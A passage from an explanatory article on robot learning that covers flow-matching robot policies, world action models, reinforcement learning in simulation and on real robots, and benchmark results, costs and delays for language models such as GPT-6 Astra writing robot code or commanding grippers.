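*From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss in this form, with extra weight on the hand's motion. The π0 paper prints the target with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since its sampling rule would lead away from the recorded motion with that sign. According to Ai and colleagues, training with this loss approximately maximises the same log-probability as the behaviour-cloning loss.

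When the robot works, there is no recorded chunk. The software starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step δ in the predicted direction:

$$a_{\tau+\delta}=a_\tau+\delta\,v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,o,l)$$

π0 takes ten steps of 0.1, and π0.7 takes five of 0.2.

The cup example shows why this method avoids the bad average. Here −1 means passing the cup on the left, +1 means passing it on the right, and half the demonstrations go each way. At first the mixture is pure noise and doesn't indicate a side, so the best prediction points toward the middle. In later steps the mixture does indicate a side. With a perfectly trained network and five steps, a start at 0.30 leads through 0.24, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.43 to 1.00, so the hand passes on the right. A start at −0.30 leads to −1.00, so it passes on the left. The random start decides the side, and the hand almost never heads for the cup.

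### Slow and fast networks

A VLA may process new camera images much less often than the robot receives commands. A robot that takes 50 commands a second and replaces its chunk after 15 or 25 of them runs the network two or three times a second. Between runs, the PD controller carries out commands from the current chunk.

The backbone takes the most computation, so in π0 it processes the images and the instruction once per chunk, and only the small expert runs again for each of the ten steps. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 separates the two networks more sharply. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (Dao, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) describes GR00T N1's backbone as producing a plan in the form of internal numbers, from which a lightweight expert generates the motion. The paper gives a time of 65 milliseconds for one run of π0.5 on a consumer graphics card.

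π0.7 can use two further networks that run more slowly. One breaks the task into steps and tells the VLA, for instance, to pick up the peeler. The other is a world model that draws what the cameras should see in the near future, because the words "open the fridge door" don't specify how to grip the handle. It starts a new drawing when the step changes or after four seconds. Both work in the background while the robot keeps moving. The arrangement recalls Gat's layered robots, with trained networks in place of the planner and of the hand-written library of behaviours.

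### Where VLAs break

A demonstration pairs thousands of images and actions with a single instruction. If a certain kitchen scene always goes with the same task, a network can predict the action from the images alone and ignore the words. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks in which objects swap positions or the instruction names a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time, and π0.5 succeeded in 11% of cases on average. Xu and colleagues reached 27% by training the action expert on images and actions alone before introducing any words. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 for the same problem by asking it to put trash in the dish bin and dishes in the trash. Ai and colleagues report that it did this significantly better than its predecessors.

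VLAs also tend to fail when the camera angle, lighting or clutter differs from the training data. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which doesn't require the network to represent what will happen after an action, so robustness depends mostly on how much the data cover. Fan and colleagues suspect the vision encoder, which turns images into tokens, because it may discard information about edges and depth before the rest of the network can use it. They built a VLA without a separate encoder and gave the action expert access to early layers as well as late ones. It performed better than other VLAs when cameras were shifted or images were noisy. But it also differed from its closest rivals in size and earlier training, so they don't attribute the whole gain to removing the encoder.

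### World action models

If VLAs are brittle because they never have to predict consequences, developers can start instead from a network that already predicts them, such as a video generator, which takes an image and a description and produces the frames that follow. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA turned a video generator into a policy. They call a model that predicts future images and actions together a world action model.

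Their model, DreamZero, takes recent camera images, an instruction and the joint angles, and outputs a short video of what should happen next along with the commands that would bring it about. Leaving out the joint angles, they factor the prediction like this:

$$\pi(o',a\mid o,l)=p(o'\mid o,l)\;p(a\mid o,o')$$

The first factor is video prediction, where *o*′ stands for the future images. The second is inverse dynamics, working out the action from what the scene looks like before and after it. If the video shows the gripper ten centimetres further left, the commands have to move it there, whatever the task is. DreamZero handles both factors in one network, which uses flow matching to turn noise into video and commands.

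| | π0.7 | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|
| Type | VLA | World action model |
| Network it starts from | Vision-language model | Video generator |
| Weights | About 5 billion | 14 billion |
| Output | 50 commands | 48 commands and the matching video |
| Motion covered | 1 second at 50 commands a second | 1.6 seconds at 30 commands a second |
| Steps from noise to motion | 5 | 4, or 1 in a faster version |

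The advantage should be greatest for new motions. Ye and colleagues argue that a VLA without robot data on untying shoelaces won't manage it, even though its backbone can recognise a shoelace. But a video generator has learned from web video how such movements look. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation and tested it on ten tasks missing from these data, including untying shoelaces and ironing. Its average score, which gives credit for partial success, was 39.5%, compared with 16.3% for the best VLA. In a similar test with a different arm, DreamZero fully completed 9 of 40 attempts, while two VLAs completed 5 and 3, so its lead was rather small.

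World action models can also learn from recordings that contain no commands, because these still train the video part. Training on twelve minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks raised DreamZero's average progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so luck may account for some of the gain.

DreamZero usually fails because it predicts a faulty video and the robot carries out the motion shown. A smaller version with five billion weights produced more faulty videos and got 21% of the way through simple pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for the full model after the same short training. Wrong predictions don't accumulate in the model's memory, because the software replaces the predicted frames with real camera images after each chunk, but this memory spans only about six seconds. Ye and colleagues also expect trouble with tasks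 that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

DreamZero's other weakness is speed. At first it needed 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of motion. Ye and colleagues cut this to 0.15 seconds, partly by using two of NVIDIA's high-end GB200 processors and partly by going from noise to motion in a single step. The single step alone lowered progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%, but special training raised it to 74%. Their table of speed-ups implies a time of about 0.6 seconds on the older H100 processor, while Dao and colleagues report three seconds. Either way, DreamZero on an H100 is several times slower than π0.5 on a consumer graphics card. According to Dao and colleagues, DreamZero also needs more memory than such a card has.

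Several groups therefore try to keep the benefit of video prediction without producing any video. In *Foresight Without Seeing*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the video network only once per chunk and pass its internal numbers about the future to a small action network. This takes 89 milliseconds, compared with 556 for an earlier world action model. In simulated tests with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, access to these numbers raised the success rate only from 53.6% to 58.5%. The rate reached 76.7% when training also pushed the numbers to represent what changes as the robot acts on objects.

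Dao and colleagues go further by using the world model only during training, so the robot runs without it. They reward a small VLA for having internal numbers similar to those of a world model. The VLA's success rate rose from 95.3% to 97.9% on one set of simulated tasks and from 48.2% to 50.5% on a harder one, though the second gain is about as large as the variation between repeated tests. Since π0.7 also uses a world model, to draw images of its goals, the two families now overlap.

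### Learning from reward in simulation

VLAs and world action models both depend on demonstrations for their actions. Reinforcement learning can do without them. A person writes a reward *r* that scores each moment, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

For a walking robot, the reward might add points for moving at the requested speed and subtract points for wasted energy and falls. The policy starts with random weights, so the robot falls over at once. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to a higher total reward than usual, and less likely if they led to a lower one. This takes many millions of steps, which would wear out a real robot, so engineers do it in simulation. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikita Rudin and colleagues, 2021)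 simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot on one graphics processor. It reports that the robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty. The policy then worked on the real robot.

A backflip needs a more detailed reward, because rewarding only an upright landing gives an untrained controller almost no guidance on how to do the flip. Xue Bin Peng and colleagues solved this for simulated characters in *DeepMimic* (2018) by rewarding them at every moment for staying close to a recorded human motion. Developers of humanoid robots now use similar rewards for acrobatics and dancing.

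Such a policy usually takes in joint angles, the body's tilt and a requested speed or motion, and outputs target angles for the joints. It can fail on a real robot if the simulation is inaccurate. For example, a gait that scored well may slip if the real floor has less grip than the simulated one. Engineers therefore randomly vary friction, weight and motor strength during training so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions. The reward can also be flawed, because a policy may earn points in a way nobody intended, such as by hopping on three legs.

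Walking suits this method because simulators model foot contact with the ground fairly well and can measure speed exactly. Folding a shirt is harder because cloth is difficult to simulate and someone has to define a score for a half-folded shirt.

### Practice on real robots

For tasks like this, Amin and colleagues let real robots practise. Their model π\*0.6 starts as a VLA with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations behind it, so it doesn't have to discover folding by chance. Their method, called RECAP, then repeats three steps for each task:

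1. The robot works by itself. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and they may take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success.
3. The VLA trains again on all the data, with a label that marks which actions improved matters.

The value function makes it possible to judge individual actions, although people only score whole attempts. If *V*(*o*) is the expected total reward from situation *o* onward, the advantage of an action is

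$$A=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and the value function assigns −400 to a half-folded shirt, predicting that 400 steps remain. Fifty steps later, the value is −300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400, or +50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the shirt had slipped and the value had instead dropped to −500, the advantage would be −150.

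RECAP reduces this number to a yes-or-no label *I*, which says whether the action counts as an improvement, and adds the label to the VLA's input. The network keeps learning from good and bad actions alike by ordinary imitation, but when the robot works, the software asks for actions with the good label. Amin and colleagues describe the improved policy with this formula:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o,l)\propto\pi(a\mid o,l)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid I,o,l)}{\pi(a\mid o,l)}\right)^{\beta}$$

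Suppose a robot grasped a collar one way (grasp A) in 80% of its attempts and another way (grasp B) in 20%, and that a quarter of the A attempts and three quarters of the B attempts were labeled good. Grasp B then makes up 43% of the good attempts, so the policy chooses it 43% of the time if β is 1. If β is 2, the share rises to 69%. Standard reinforcement learning would adjust the probability of each action directly, but that probability is hard to compute for a flow-matching network. Labels can be used with any network.

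Practice more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. According to Amin and colleagues, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It also assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

The method still needs people to judge the attempts, and it improves one task at a time, so practice at folding shirts produces a robot specialized in laundry. It also depends on an accurate value function. If that network rates a crumpled shirt as nearly finished, the method labels the wrong actions as good.

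Ai and colleagues combined these gains in one model, π0.7, by training it on recordings of the π\*0.6 specialists, among much other data, with the quality labels attached. In Physical Intelligence's own tests, π0.7 matched the specialists at espresso, boxes and laundry without extra training for these tasks, and it completed more boxes and laundry per hour than they did. A version trained without the recordings of robots working by themselves did worse on all three tasks.

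## Language models that write robot code or steer the robot themselves

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on a very large collection of robot recordings. General language models learn mostly from text, images and code, but researchers have also used them to control robots since 2022. A model can pick the robot's next move from a list of skills, write a program or a training reward, or process camera images and command the position of the gripper. These approaches differ in how much of the movement somebody has prepared beforehand. Anthropic has tested models on commanding the torque of each motor, writing controller code, training a controller from scratch and giving high-level instructions to a policy that already works.

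### Picking from a list of skills

In 2022 Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google connected a language model to a one-armed robot on wheels. Their system, SayCan, had 551 skills, each with a short text description and a trained policy for carrying it out. Language models of that time could not move a robot, but Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that they could break "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, and that they had enough general knowledge to choose a rag over a placemat.

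In each cycle, SayCan's software gives every skill *k* two scores and multiplies them:

$$\text{next skill}=\arg\max_k\;p(\text{description}_k\mid\text{instruction, steps so far})\times p(\text{success}_k\mid\text{image})$$

The first score, from the language model, is the probability of the skill's description being the next line of a plan. The second, from a network trained on robot data, estimates whether the skill would work from where the robot stands. Suppose "pick up the rag" gets 0.5 from the language model but only 0.1 from the other network because no rag is in view, giving a product of 0.05. "Find a rag" gets 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27, so the robot does that. The software then adds "find a rag" to the plan and scores every skill again, repeating this until the best next line is "done".

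Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a sensible series of skills for 84% of them and completed 74%. *EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor called Inner Monologue also fed the model the result of each step. Neither system could do anything outside its list of skills. Williams writes that producing the movements was a bigger obstacle than planning them.

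Far better language models have not removed that obstacle. Toropov, who works for Toloka, which sells AI training data and model evaluations, tested several ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to the same two-armed robot. When Astra chose among ready-made motions based on text descriptions, the robot put an object into a container in only 5 of 20 scenes. Jev, a classifier model from Typesafe, failed in all 20.

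### Writing the program

A model that writes code can combine a few basic functions in ways nobody listed. Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google showed this in *Code as Policies* (2022). They gave a language model examples of instructions paired with short programs, and then a new instruction. For "put the red block in the leftmost bowl", the model might write this:

```
block  = find("red block")
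bowls  = find_all("bowl")
target = leftmost(bowls)
pick_and_place(block, target)
```

The robot's software then runs the program. The two `find` functions call an image-recognition network and return positions. The last line calls inverse kinematics and the low-level controller, as in the conveyor cell. If `leftmost` does not exist yet, the software prompts the model to write it, and the function may only need to pick the bowl with the smallest horizontal coordinate. When the program finishes, the model writes a new one for the next instruction.

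Somebody still has to supply functions such as `pick_and_place`, and Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called CaP-X to measure how much models depend on them. The Decoder reports that success fell sharply when the models had to assemble a grasp from separate steps: finding the object's pixels, processing the depth image, planning the grasp and solving the inverse kinematics. Giving the models raw camera images made the results worse, perhaps because developers rarely train them to reason about code and physical movement together. A Gemini model did the best programming in these tests, according to Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw*.

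Programs improve a great deal when a model can test and revise them. In *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, a model rewrites robot code over many rounds, using the results of earlier versions. The final code succeeded in 490 of 700 simulated trials, while a program that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote in one go succeeded in 210. The final code ran without calling a language model, whereas an earlier system by the CaP-X group called one up to 66 times in a single trial. On LIBERO-PRO, the rearranged tasks on which OpenVLA and π0 failed every time, the rewritten code succeeded in 45% of trials.

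A similar approach works on real robot arms. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes ACE-CaP-0, a preprint in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot with three cameras. The robot ran each task 30 times with the model disconnected, and succeeded in 92% of the trials. The programs controlled the robot just as hand-written code would. But success on eight chosen tasks is weak evidence that the approach would work on others.

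Astra wrote Toropov a program that finds objects with an image-segmentation network, builds a three-dimensional scene and plans a path. One engineer finished the job in a couple of evenings, and Toropov estimates that it would once have taken several engineers several months. The robot succeeded in 60% of the scenes with one object and one container. It succeeded in 30% of the scenes with three objects and two containers, where the instruction specified which object went where. The program was good at identifying the right object. Most failures came from cases that it did not cover, and it failed almost every time on clamps and other oddly shaped objects.

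So the qualification problem remains when a machine writes the code, but it becomes easier to manage. A model can add a branch for clamps in minutes once someone or something has noticed that clamps are a problem. Such a failure is harmless in a laboratory, but a household robot would meet many of its unusual cases for the first time in front of its owner. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-author of CaP-X, is more hopeful. He told Cuarto Poder that AI-written code could bridge the gap between conventional engineering, which is reliable but doesn't generalise, and VLAs, which generalise but aren't yet safe.

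### Writing the reward

A language model can also write the reward function for reinforcement learning, while a trained policy controls the robot's movement. In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the simulator's code and a description of the task, and it wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The software trained a policy on each, then gave GPT-4 data on how well the policies did and how each term of the best reward had changed during training, which it used to write 16 new candidates. After five rounds, its rewards were better than human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

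None of this happens while the robot works. Like any other policy trained by reinforcement learning, the robot's policy takes in joint angles and outputs target angles many times a second. People still wrote the score that the software used to judge the policies.

NVIDIA's ENPIRE, published in June 2026, moves the whole loop onto real robots. According to *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*, coding agents reset the task, check whether an attempt succeeded, evaluate policies on several robots in parallel, and study logs and research papers to improve the training code. The agents NVIDIA tried, based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, independently developed different training methods.

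Hobbyists can do a modest version of this. Cuarto Poder describes some users of a cheap open-source arm who applied the wrong settings when setting it up by hand, which made its motors overheat and almost break. With help from Codex and an agent called OpenClaw, they then got a script that made the arm grip a red ball, and they trained a model to control the arm.

### Commanding the gripper

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, presenting it as the world's best model for using a computer. Williams noticed that its most striking demonstrations were three-dimensional models of things like a car transmission. This made people wonder whether Astra could also guide a robot. A week later Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video in which Astra used a cheap arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with remarkably good results on the fifth attempt. Other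 users had it slice cucumbers and solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation. Wenli Xiao at Carnegie Mellon gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and it repeated the task with a robot arm on the first try.

Videos like these do not show how often an attempt fails. The first useful counts came from Robocurve, a start-up that builds robot tests. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes its set-up, which used two real arms and the following cycle:

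1. The harness sends Astra images from a camera above the table and one on each wrist, along with the current state of the arms.
2. Astra returns seven numbers for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for its opening.
3. Inverse kinematics turns these into joint angles, and the low-level controller moves the arms there.
4. The cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again.

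Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the right place, then failed in the last few millimetres. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the puzzle could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, but even 32% is far below the 95% Astra achieved with the block.

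Insertion is hard in this setup because the arm has to react while the piece is touching the rim, and Astra gets only still images between moves. Physical Intelligence has used reinforcement learning on the robot itself to address the same problem in the last millimetres of tasks involving small screws and network cables.

Astra does much worse when it commands joints instead of grippers. Huxiu describes a user who had it set the joint angles of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times a second. The simulation had to pause during each call to the model, and 250 calls produced about five seconds of walking. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026) reports a similar test on an obstacle course, where none of five attempts reached the goal. One 30-second run took 250 calls of about 40 seconds each, nearly three hours of waiting.

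*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) reached the same conclusion for arms, finding that gripper positions worked better than joint angles. It also found that Astra could direct a real humanoid if a fast trained controller handled the legs. In these tests Astra moved cameras on purpose to get a better view of what it had to handle next, which is unusual for a robot policy.

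Toropov's comparison is the clearest evidence that direct control can beat a program written by the same model. On the harder of his two tests, Astra succeeded in 90% of the 20 scenes when it worked from images and commanded the gripper itself, while the program it had written succeeded in 30%, with the same scenes and underlying robot controller. The test was small and run by one laboratory, which had to adjust the set-up for Astra's delays, but the gap is too large to be luck. It also fits Toropov's account of why the program failed, since a model that processes a new image before each move does not need a separate branch of code for clamps.

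### Against specialised robot models

Astra's most publicised result came from *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark by researchers from the University of Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua and elsewhere. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks for real two-armed robots. The real-robot tasks have fixed rules for the lighting, the layout and how to reset the scene. Astra was briefly first in the simulated ranking, ahead of π0.5 and other specialised models.

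Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* attributes Astra's rank to the mix of tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but badly on tasks that required precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models did well on precision tasks and badly on knowledge tasks, so one of them might have ranked first if the test had included a couple more precision tasks.

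The Galbot team compared Astra with π0.5 and also combined them. In the combined system, π0.5 proposes 50 commands, and Astra either lets the first few run (at most 15) or replaces them with a short correction. All of these results are from simulation.

| Test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Astra reviewing π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, ten tasks without training data (success) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
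| RoboDojo, ten tasks (success) | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Ten tasks for robot hands with fingers (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

RoboLab mostly involves picking up the right object with one arm and putting it in the right place. Neither model had data on these tasks, and π0.5 hindered more than it helped. The RoboDojo tasks include folding clothes and building towers with two arms, and π0.5 had training data for them. The hand tasks need several fingers to close on an object together, and Astra on its own often pushed the object away. π0.5 had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task.

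The RoboDojo row probably makes Astra look better than it is. The Galbot team deliberately chose tasks with room for improvement, and six of the ten came from the group where π0.5 had done worst. The figure for π0.5 also comes from published results, not from the same trials. The combination's advantage over Astra alone is clearer, because both were tested on identical scenes. The combination got full marks for folding clothes, where Astra alone scored 40. About 86% of the combination's movements came directly from π0.5, so Astra contributed mainly by detecting when π0.5 was about to do the wrong thing.

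However, Astra scored 100 at sorting objects by type when it worked alone and only 71 with π0.5's proposals. If the trained policy is poorly suited to a task, Astra's effort goes into correcting bad suggestions.

RoboColiseum, another simulated test, produced a similar split in October with four language models in the same harness. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.3% and Astra second with 76.0%. The language models were far ahead of specialised policies at following instructions and spatial reasoning, but all four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once the instruction mentioned the handles.

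### How much the harness matters

The same model can do much better or worse depending on its harness. The Joint Research Team paired Astra with π0.5 and found that success rose substantially when Astra reviewed and corrected the proposed movements before the robot made them, though frequent reviews used many tokens. Reviewing longer stretches of movement at a time gave a better balance between success and token use. Astra also did better, and needed fewer calls, when the number of commands it sent at once could vary with the situation.

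A Robocurve experiment with real arms shows how much a better harness can achieve with the same model. Astra had to stand three bottles upright. In the original set-up it waited for a new model response after each command. Robocurve then added tools, developed through Codex, that let Astra vary the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives the results:

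| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of the model per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Chance alone would produce a difference in successes this large only about 3% of the time. The relative saving is even greater per success. Each success cost about $329 with the original controls and about $13 with the new ones.

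Feedback and memory are just as important. RoboColiseum tested Astra without feedback on how far each movement had missed its commanded target. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time per task rose from 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of its earlier moves, Astra put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

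A harness can also let a model keep what it learned from practice. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra wrote programs for the robot's basic interface, summarized a successful attempt, and used both to work faster later. The Joint Research Team gave Astra each benchmark's training demonstrations before the test. Astra turned them into a folder of instructions, sample motions, pictures and Python programs, which it consulted during each trial, without any change to its weights. On four simulated humanoid tasks, this raised the success rate from 71% to 91%. The folder helped much less when the test differed from the demonstrations, a weakness that trained policies also have.

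The team also gave Astra ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 82%, because it could notice a failed grasp and try again. Specialised models did not have the extra steps in their published results. The team found that real robots can rarely use them, since a second attempt takes time, adds wear to the machine and may come too late, for example if the robot has already broken a glass.

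A humanoid test from November also lets models practise. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated Unitree G1 by writing and running code, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. The model practises every task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes with other rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, again with partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 trials. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months old, scored 46.1.

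All nine models in this test steered the robot through a warehouse without moving a package, and Astra played a toy piano correctly. None put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. In a separate trial, the models had information that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine still broke it at least once. As with robot arms, the language models were good at deciding where to go and what to do but weak at holding things.

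### Time and money

Toropov paid about $5 for each episode of direct control. The Galbot team's runs on RoboDojo used 22.6 million tokens per attempt when Astra worked alone and 12.5 million when it reviewed π0.5's proposals. The Joint Research Team estimates a cost of about a dollar per million tokens, because nearly all the tokens are repeated input that OpenAI bills cheaply. At that rate, each attempt cost the Galbot team roughly $23 with Astra alone and $12 with Astra reviewing π0.5's proposals.

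π0.5 is in another class. It computes a new chunk of motion in about 65 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. If the card draws 400 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, four minutes of work cost half a cent. This leaves out the card itself and, more importantly, the demonstrations and training that the policy needs before it can do the task.

Which option is cheaper therefore depends on how often the task comes up. If recording demonstrations and fine-tuning a policy cost $5,000, and direct control costs $5 per attempt, the specialised policy pays for itself after about a thousand attempts. A warehouse might reach that number in a few days, while a household that assembles one bookcase a year never will. AI-written programs are a compromise, since the model is paid for once and the program then costs almost nothing to run, but so far they have done well only on tasks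 known in advance.

The delay is harder to get around than the price. A robot can stand still for ten seconds before it picks up a block, but not while it carries a full cup past a child. The Joint Research Team built a trial benchmark in which the simulated world keeps moving while the model computes, and Astra sometimes gave commands based on a scene that had already changed. It also failed to track changes it had made itself, and left a refrigerator open.

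### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Some researchers think they could. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model might well handle both the reasoning and the movements. Roboticists had long wondered which company would become the OpenAI of robotics, and Huxiu quotes Zeeshan Zia, a scientist at Amazon, as saying it may be OpenAI itself rather than Physical Intelligence or its competitor Skild.

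The speed of recent progress supports them. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot policies across many benchmarks, and two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now hold the top two places. The leader's rating rose ninefold in the three months to late November, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months. The rating measures the odds that a policy will beat π0, so a ninefold rise doesn't mean nine times as many finished tasks. Playground also sells evaluations. But it reports that on five older benchmarks, the leading policy now succeeds in four out of five attempts or more on 43% of the tasks, up from 25%. It also found strong improvement on precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in the previous year.

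Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything. He says it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot, which would need a small onboard model in case the internet connection fails. Playground acknowledges that the leading systems are slow and expensive and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, says the model has "kind of shocked people" but is not very useful at the moment. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the robot-learning conference in Austin in November, describes roboticists as uneasy about OpenAI and Anthropic and divided over how to build general-purpose robots.

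Much of this disagreement is about whether fine movement requires experience with robots. If it does, a model trained mainly on text and images will keep failing at the last few millimetres of a movement, however well it reasons, and someone will have to train a policy for that part. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to copy how language models are built, with imitation on a huge scale followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Robotics would then adopt the language-model companies' methods, but the models would still learn from robot data. Whether a model is general or specialised would matter less, because OpenAI could add such data to its next model as easily as Physical Intelligence could.

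For now the evidence favours using both. Astra with π0.5 beat either one alone on the two-armed and many-fingered tasks, and Astra alone was better only where the movements were simple. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, makes a related prediction in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that once a robot can reliably perform single dexterous acts, the intelligence needed to chain them into complex tasks will already be available. Delay and cost could shift the balance either way. Better tools alone cut both by three quarters or more in the bottle experiment, but standing up three bottles still took 4 minutes.

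Williams expects roboticists to rely on Astra even if it never controls robots directly, because it can produce simulations and training data. Lingxiao Guo has already used it to build a simulation in which a specialised policy could practise. He gave Astra camera recordings and motion data from a real robot, and it calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene and estimated the objects' physical properties.

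## What people still write, and whether that counts as dependence

When GPT-6 Astra commanded a gripper from camera images, nobody had written down the movements. But other software carried out its commands, and people had chosen the task. Whether that counts as depending on human code is a question of what "depends" means, and it can mean at least four things.

### Four kinds of dependence

| Kind | What people supply | Welding arm | Robot with a learned policy |
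|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the robot does in each situation | Every position along the weld | Nothing, since training sets the policy |
| Running software | The code that the robot's computers execute | All of it | Everything around the network |
| Objective and training | What counts as success, and how the robot learns it | A drawing of the weld, which the engineer turns into a program | Demonstrations, rewards, and the choice of data and loss |
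| Limits | What the robot must never do | A fence, speed limits, an emergency stop | Joint limits, speed limits, an emergency stop |

Dependence for behaviour means hand-written control, which no engineer can provide for a stranger's kitchen. A robot can lose this kind of dependence and keep the other three, or lose the four in a different order. The robot whose programs Claude Opus 5.5 helped to write follows explicit code for every movement, but much of that code didn't come from a person.

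People who say that AI frees robots from human code usually mean that people no longer program the robot's behaviour. Those who disagree often point out that people still write the training goals or the motor software. The two sides may therefore agree about how every part of the robot works and disagree only about what "dependence" means.

### The software around a learned policy

A robot with a learned policy still runs a good deal of ordinary software. The exact list varies, but on a typical arm it looks like this:

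| Part | What it does | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and drivers | Collect images and joint angles, and pass commands to the motors | Open-source developers and component makers |
| Inference software | Multiplies the inputs by the policy's weights | Chip makers and open-source developers |
| Policy | Selects the next chunk of motion | Training sets the weights, but people write the code that defines the layers |
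| Action execution | Stores the chunk, discards outdated commands, and fills in points between commands | The robot's developer |
| Kinematics | Turns gripper positions into joint angles, if the policy outputs positions | The arm's manufacturer |
| Motor loops | Compute torques and currents a thousand or more times a second | Makers of arms and motor drives |
| Joint and speed limits | Cut back or reject commands outside the permitted range | The manufacturer, often with tighter values from whoever installs the robot |
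| Emergency stop | Halts the motors when someone presses the button | Safety engineers, partly as wiring instead of code |

Suppose the policy sends 50 commands a second, and one sets the shoulder joint's target to 1.9 radians when its limit is 1.7. The limit software replaces 1.9 with 1.7. If the joint may turn at no more than 2 radians per second, the target can move by at most 0.04 radians per command, so the software spreads a jump of 0.3 radians over eight commands. The motor loop runs a thousand times a second, or 20 times per command, so the action-execution code must also supply the targets in between.

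None of this code depends on whether the arm is holding a plate or a towel. The program for the conveyor cell grew with every new case, but a learned policy can learn a hundred more tasks without the code around it getting longer. So the number of lines people wrote is a poor measure of how much of the robot's behaviour they specified.

The surrounding code can also be minimal. The kitchen robots had no code for detecting collisions, and a joint limit does not prevent an arm from knocking over a glass, because the arm can reach the glass with every joint inside its range.

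### Cases where companies removed written code

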